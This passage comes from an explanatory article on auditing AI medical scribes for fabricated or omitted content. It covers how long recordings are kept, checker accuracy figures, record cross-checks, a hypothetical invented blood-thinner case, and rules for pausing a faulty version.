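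The list in the last row has to cover more than letters and medication lists. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee traces an error from a scribe's note into the patient's problem list, a registry and an analytics database.

### How long recordings last

Some organisations delete recordings the same day, and others keep them indefinitely. UChicago Medicine's *AI in the exam room* says that recordings are often deleted on the day of the visit and always within a week. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, according to The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026). Microsoft keeps them for up to 90 days, according to its *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*. Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, the software keeps everything unless the customer sets a limit, which can be as short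 as one day.

*Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of a New England Journal of Medicine article by the patient support group IPCSG, reports that most US institutions delete the transcript once the clinician has finalised the note, and that many never receive the audio. In the earlier example, eight months passed between the invented penicillin allergy and the patient's infection. Even Microsoft's 90-day retention period would have ended long before anyone had a reason to look for the recording.

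Deletion protects patients' privacy, since nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. UChicago Medicine promises "no secondary data use, no long-term archives".

Hospitals also fear lawsuits, which IPCSG gives as the main reason for deletion in the United States. James Flynn, a health care lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, would classify an AI output by whether it materially informed or documented a clinical decision. He accepts that prompts and confidence scores may help an audit even if they don't belong beside the clinician's note, but warns that keeping too much creates litigation risk. Microsoft tells customers that whether its drafts are part of the legal record depends on the customer's policies, record system and local law. Deletion is legally risky too, because a recording might have shown, for example, that the doctor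 asked about allergies.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. However, the guidance's sample wording for patients promises deletion as soon as the clinician has checked the notes, so a hospital that kept recordings for audit would have to change that wording.

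Under the guidance, organisations should also pause deletion when a patient asks for a copy of their data. A patient who disputes the accuracy of the data can ask the organisation to restrict its use, which pauses deletion until the organisation has considered the request. Both rules could preserve evidence of a fabrication, but only if the patient asks before the recording is deleted.

A reasonable compromise is to keep text records for every note but audio for only some. Drafts, edit logs and version numbers take up little space and reveal less than a recording. For the audio, a hospital whose clinicians sign 50,000 notes a month could select 500 of them at random, each on the day it is signed, and move those recordings to a restricted store until reviewers have checked them. It could do the same for any note that a clinician, patient or automated check has flagged, and delete the other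 recordings on the usual schedule.

In the penicillin case, the recording would have only a 1% chance of being in the random sample. The saved draft would still prove that the scribe, not the doctor, added the allergy, but it would not rule out that someone mentioned an allergy during the visit.

### Comparing the note with the conversation

The most direct check is to look in the transcript for the basis of each statement in the note. Searching for individual words isn't enough. At the same workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a decision to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because a patient had serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A word search would have missed the error because tacrolimus appeared in both the conversation and the note. In the audit by Fox and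 colleagues, two scribes made a similar mistake in the same consultation, recording a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

An AI checker that reads for meaning can do better, though the companion paper found a large blind spot. Fox and colleagues started with 112 notes that they had checked against the transcripts and corrected. They made 293 copies with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Eight simple checkers then judged the copies and the originals. The checkers differed in their instructions, scoring and how many times they read each note.

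The checkers rated the faulty copy below its original in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted. Ties counted as half, so chance would give 50%. Fox and colleagues also tested the checker that their own company, Composo, uses in production, which scored 89% on additions and alterations and 52% on omissions. They attribute the gap to omissions leaving no sentence for the checker to look up in the transcript.

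This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to find fabrications, and the cheapest of the eight checkers cost $0.004 a note. But a hospital's task is harder, because it has no clean version of a faulty note to compare it with. When Fox and colleagues ran the best of the eight on single texts from MEDEC, the collection of notes with planted errors, it caught 51.3% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. Those texts had no transcripts, so the checker might do better with one.

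Rewording the instructions, asking the checker to vote eight times and letting software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable way to find omissions. The researchers had more success when they had the checker first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. They tried this as a series of separate steps and as a single request that let the model reason at greater length. They tested both methods on the altered notes and on 261 of the commercial scribes' notes from their earlier audit.

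| Method | Notes tested | Omissions caught | False alarms | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | Altered copies | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Separate steps | Commercial scribes' notes | 51.7% | 22.4% | Not given |
| Single request | Altered copies | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Single request | Commercial scribes' notes | 85.1% | 44.2% | Not given |
| Single request, with a new threshold | Commercial scribes' notes | 32.2% | 5.2% | Not given |

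The "omissions caught" column shows what share of the notes with omissions the checker flagged. The false alarm figures for the commercial scribes' notes are upper limits, because some notes counted as clean probably had real omissions that the earlier audit's strict reviewers had rejected. Even so, a hospital could not copy the vendor's threshold and expect the advertised error rate. It would have to set a threshold using its own notes and recheck it after each change to the scribe or the checker.

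The slower method is more useful to reviewers because its flag shows which fact is missing, such as an allergy to clindamycin. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a confirmed omission, it identified the same missing fact as the earlier audit. But it was poor at finding additions, because an invented sentence does not reduce the share of true facts that a note contains. A hospital that wants to catch both kinds of error probably needs two checkers.

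Neither method could reliably detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if it appeared elsewhere in the note. The slower one caught none of 57 such cases and the faster one caught four. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a doctor who reads the whole note would find the fact. They are more worrying if the missing entry belongs in an allergy list that other software reads.

### Comparing the note with the rest of the record

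A checker can also compare a note with the patient's earlier records. If a note says a patient "continues" a drug with no prescription on record, someone should ask why. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker of this kind for AI-written clinical text. It splits the text into single statements and looks for support for each one in the patient's electronic record.

In the published version of the study, Fox and colleagues tested the checker on summaries of hospital stays. Its best set-up agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), compared with 92.7% in an earlier version. Agreement doesn't measure the share of fabrications caught. If 50 of 1,000 statements were false, a checker that approved everything would agree with an accurate reviewer 95% of the time and catch none of the false statements.

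The method also suits a hospital summary better than a scribe's note, because a summary should contain only what is already in the record, while much of a consultation note is new. If a patient reports chest pain for the first time today, only the transcript can confirm it. Old records can also be wrong. Once an invented allergy has entered the allergy list, a checker that relies on the list will approve every later note that repeats it.

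Other checks look for content that could not be true of the visit. For example, a rule could flag any telephone consultation whose note contains a physical examination, if the record gives the visit type correctly. It would need exceptions, such as for home blood pressure readings that patients give over the phone. It would also miss an invented examination in a face-to-face visit, where an examination is plausible.

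A check for repeated sentences would catch some absurd errors. In another talk at the workshop, Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan showed an AI-written note in which a patient had no pain when lifting her leg to get in and out of a car. The note then repeated the sentence for a surfboard, a tugboat, a funicular and dozens of other ways to travel. Such checks are easy to run, but they catch the errors that a clinician is most likely to notice anyway.

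### Learning from edits, corrections and complaints

Edit logs cover every note without anyone having to listen to a recording. If doctors start deleting twice as many drug entries on the day of an update, the new version may be inventing drugs. A fall in editing is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The logs also don't directly show the fabrications that doctors left in.

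Later corrections can reveal some scribe errors. If a scribe wrongly records a penicillin allergy, for example, a pharmacist might delete it after talking to the patient. If the record system only notes that the allergy was removed, the deletion looks the same as one made after a test ruled the allergy out. But if the pharmacist has to choose between "no longer allergic" and "entered in error", and the system links the deleted entry to the note that created it, an analyst can count such errors by scribe and by version. The pharmacist doesn't need to suspect the scribe or file a report. This method only catches errors that someone questions, though, and a correction at the hospital may never reach the family doctor's system.

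Patients' questions about their notes can go into the same system. A hospital could give these messages their own category and link each one to the scribe's draft, so staff can see whether the scribe wrote the disputed sentence.

### Linking a fabrication to later care

When reviewers confirm a fabrication in a signed note, they can look for its effects. They first search for orders, prescriptions, allergy entries and referrals that staff created from the note or soon after it. They then look for the same claim in later notes and letters, and use the record system's access log to see who opened the original note. Finally, they ask whether anyone made a decision that the false entry could explain.

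Even a close match doesn't prove that the entry caused the decision. A doctor might choose an alternative to penicillin because of local resistance, without looking at the allergy list. An invented referral might lead to an appointment that the doctor would have arranged anyway. The doctor's explanation helps, but it may be unreliable months later.

Comparing groups of patients gives better evidence of whether false entries changed treatment. For example, reviewers might find 50 patients whose records listed a false penicillin allergy and who later needed antibiotics, 30 of whom received an alternative to penicillin. If 10 of 50 similar patients with no recorded allergy also received an alternative, the false entries probably account for about 20 of the 30 decisions. The comparison can't identify which 20, and it fails if the two groups differ in other ways that affect the choice of antibiotic.

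Good surveillance interferes with research on how fabricated entries affect patients, because staff must correct a dangerous entry as soon as they find it. The entries that last long enough to affect care are the ones the system missed at first, so a study that followed only promptly detected fabrications would make fabrications look safer than they are. Researchers also need to trace older notes, but the recordings for most of those will be gone.

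Studies can also compare care after visits with and without a scribe. Yazdany summarises such research on one slide, stating that scribes increase documentation of symptoms but decrease clinical action. This might mean that doctors overlook symptoms in longer notes, or that scribes record minor complaints that doctors rightly don't act on. An average difference in care can't show whether false entries contributed to it.

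### An invented blood thinner

In a hypothetical case, a woman with an irregular heartbeat has a telephone appointment with her family doctor. They agree to discuss blood thinners, which would lower her risk of a stroke, at her next visit. The AI scribe's draft note includes the line "continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily", but she has never taken apixaban, a common blood thinner. The doctor signs the note. The scribe adds the drug to her medication list and drafts a referral letter to a heart clinic, which copies the drug from the letter into its own record.

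The error could hurt her because the heart specialist may assume she is already protected against a stroke. In an emergency, another doctor might withhold a treatment because it is dangerous for people on blood thinners.

Overnight, one automated check finds that the transcript never mentions apixaban as a current drug, and another finds no prescription for it. The system stops the recording from being deleted. On Wednesday a reviewer listens to the call, confirms the fabrication and rings the doctor, who checks with the patient that she isn't taking the drug.

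The doctor then removes apixaban from the medication list, marks it as entered in error and adds a dated correction to the note. The original wording must stay available because anyone investigating later will need to know what other clinicians read. The practice uses its list of destinations to contact the heart clinic and anyone else who received the letter, and asks each to correct its copy and confirm the correction. NHS England says it is important to correct other records that contain the wrong information, but it doesn't describe a way to find them all.

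Staff still need to search for copies of the false entry that are not on any list. The heart clinic may have sent its own letter to a pharmacist, and an AI summary may have copied the drug from the medication list. The doctor should also bring forward the conversation about blood thinners, since the false entry may already have delayed it.

The reviewer next searches 60,000 notes from the same software version for any that list a blood thinner with no matching prescription. The search finds 25 notes. In 19, the patient gets the drug from a hospital specialist, and in the other six, the scribe invented it. All six came from the same template for telephone reviews. The practice turns off the template and sends the vendor the drafts, version number and recordings, as the privacy agreement allows.

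The vendor reruns the recordings through the software and reproduces the fault. It sends other customers a notice with the product, version, template, false wording and search instructions, but no patient details. Each site reports how many notes it searched and how many invented entries it found. A report of none in 40,000 notes is also useful, because those notes count when calculating how often the fault occurs.

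### When to pause a version, and whom to tell

A reviewer needs written definitions of severity before deciding how quickly to act. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models grading the same details without such definitions agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66, though they graded a different set of details. In two separate exercises, clinicians' grades matched the rubric's existing grades for 25 of 32 items and were never more than one grade away.

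Severity grades also depend on context. A physician quickly regraded ten missing facts that the slower checker had called critical, and agreed about only one. After reviewing the context, the physician agreed about six. A hospital that pauses its scribe after any "critical" error should first have a second clinician look at the patient's record.

No health body appears to have published a tested threshold for pausing a scribe. The rules in this table are illustrative.

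| Severity | Example | Correct the record | Pause the version or template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: could cause serious harm | Invented allergy, blood thinner or cancer diagnosis | Same day | After two similar cases, or one that the vendor can reproduce |
| Moderate: could change care without serious harm | Invented referral or follow-up test | Within a week | If the monthly count passes a limit set in advance |
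| Minor: unlikely to change care | Wrong description of the patient's job | At the next contact | No, but include it in the monthly results |

The limit for a monthly count has to allow for chance. If a hospital's checks normally confirm nine moderate fabrications a month, chance alone would produce 18 or more in about 0.5% of months, so a limit of 18 would cause few false alarms. But if an update doubled the true rate, the count would reach that limit in only about 53% of months, and if the rate tripled, in about 97%. A lower limit would detect a doubling sooner but would interrupt clinicians with more false alarms. Any limit also has to rise with the number of notes checked.

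Pausing a version might mean returning to the previous one, disabling a template or having clinicians type their notes. The old version may have its own faults, and clinicians will also make mistakes when typing. If a fault affects only one template, turning off the whole scribe could do more harm than good. The contract should specify who can order a pause and whether the vendor can restore an old version for one customer.

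The signing clinician and the patient should be told about the false entry first, followed by everyone who received a copy of it. If the error is critical, the hospital's safety team and the vendor need to know the same day. Other users of the product should be told once there is enough information to search for the fault, even if its cause is still unknown. The usual reports to regulators and incident systems still apply, and NHS England notes that Care Quality Commission inspectors may look for a working process for reporting AI incidents.

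### Monitoring that already exists

UCSF has one of the more developed programmes, the Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC), which monitors AI tools across the health system after staff start using them. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, the team reviewed earlier studies and used a rapid consensus process to choose measures that were feasible and focused on immediate priorities such as safety, equity and workflow. The team first tried these measures on the health system's AI scribe.

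Yazdany's slides show several of these measures in use. The average progress note grew about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. The team tracks whether doctors' editing changes over time, separately for the patient's history and for the assessment and plan. It also collects feedback that doctors submit inside the scribe and is building language models to find comments that describe critical safety events.

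None of this yet measures how often signed notes contain fabrications. A longer note may contain more padding or more of what the patient said, and feedback covers only what doctors notice. The slides also describe a problem that counting false sentences would miss. When Yazdany wrote her own assessments, she explained why she preferred one treatment to another. The scribe's version listed the drugs and doses without the reasoning, and she doesn't use that part of the draft.

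Few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring in real use, according to AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, the summary of a conference panel led by UCSF's Sara Murray. Platt's slides report that 65% of hospitals evaluate their AI for accuracy and 44% for bias, but these figures cover AI in general, and an evaluation can be a single test before launch. Lee describes monitoring in practice as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".
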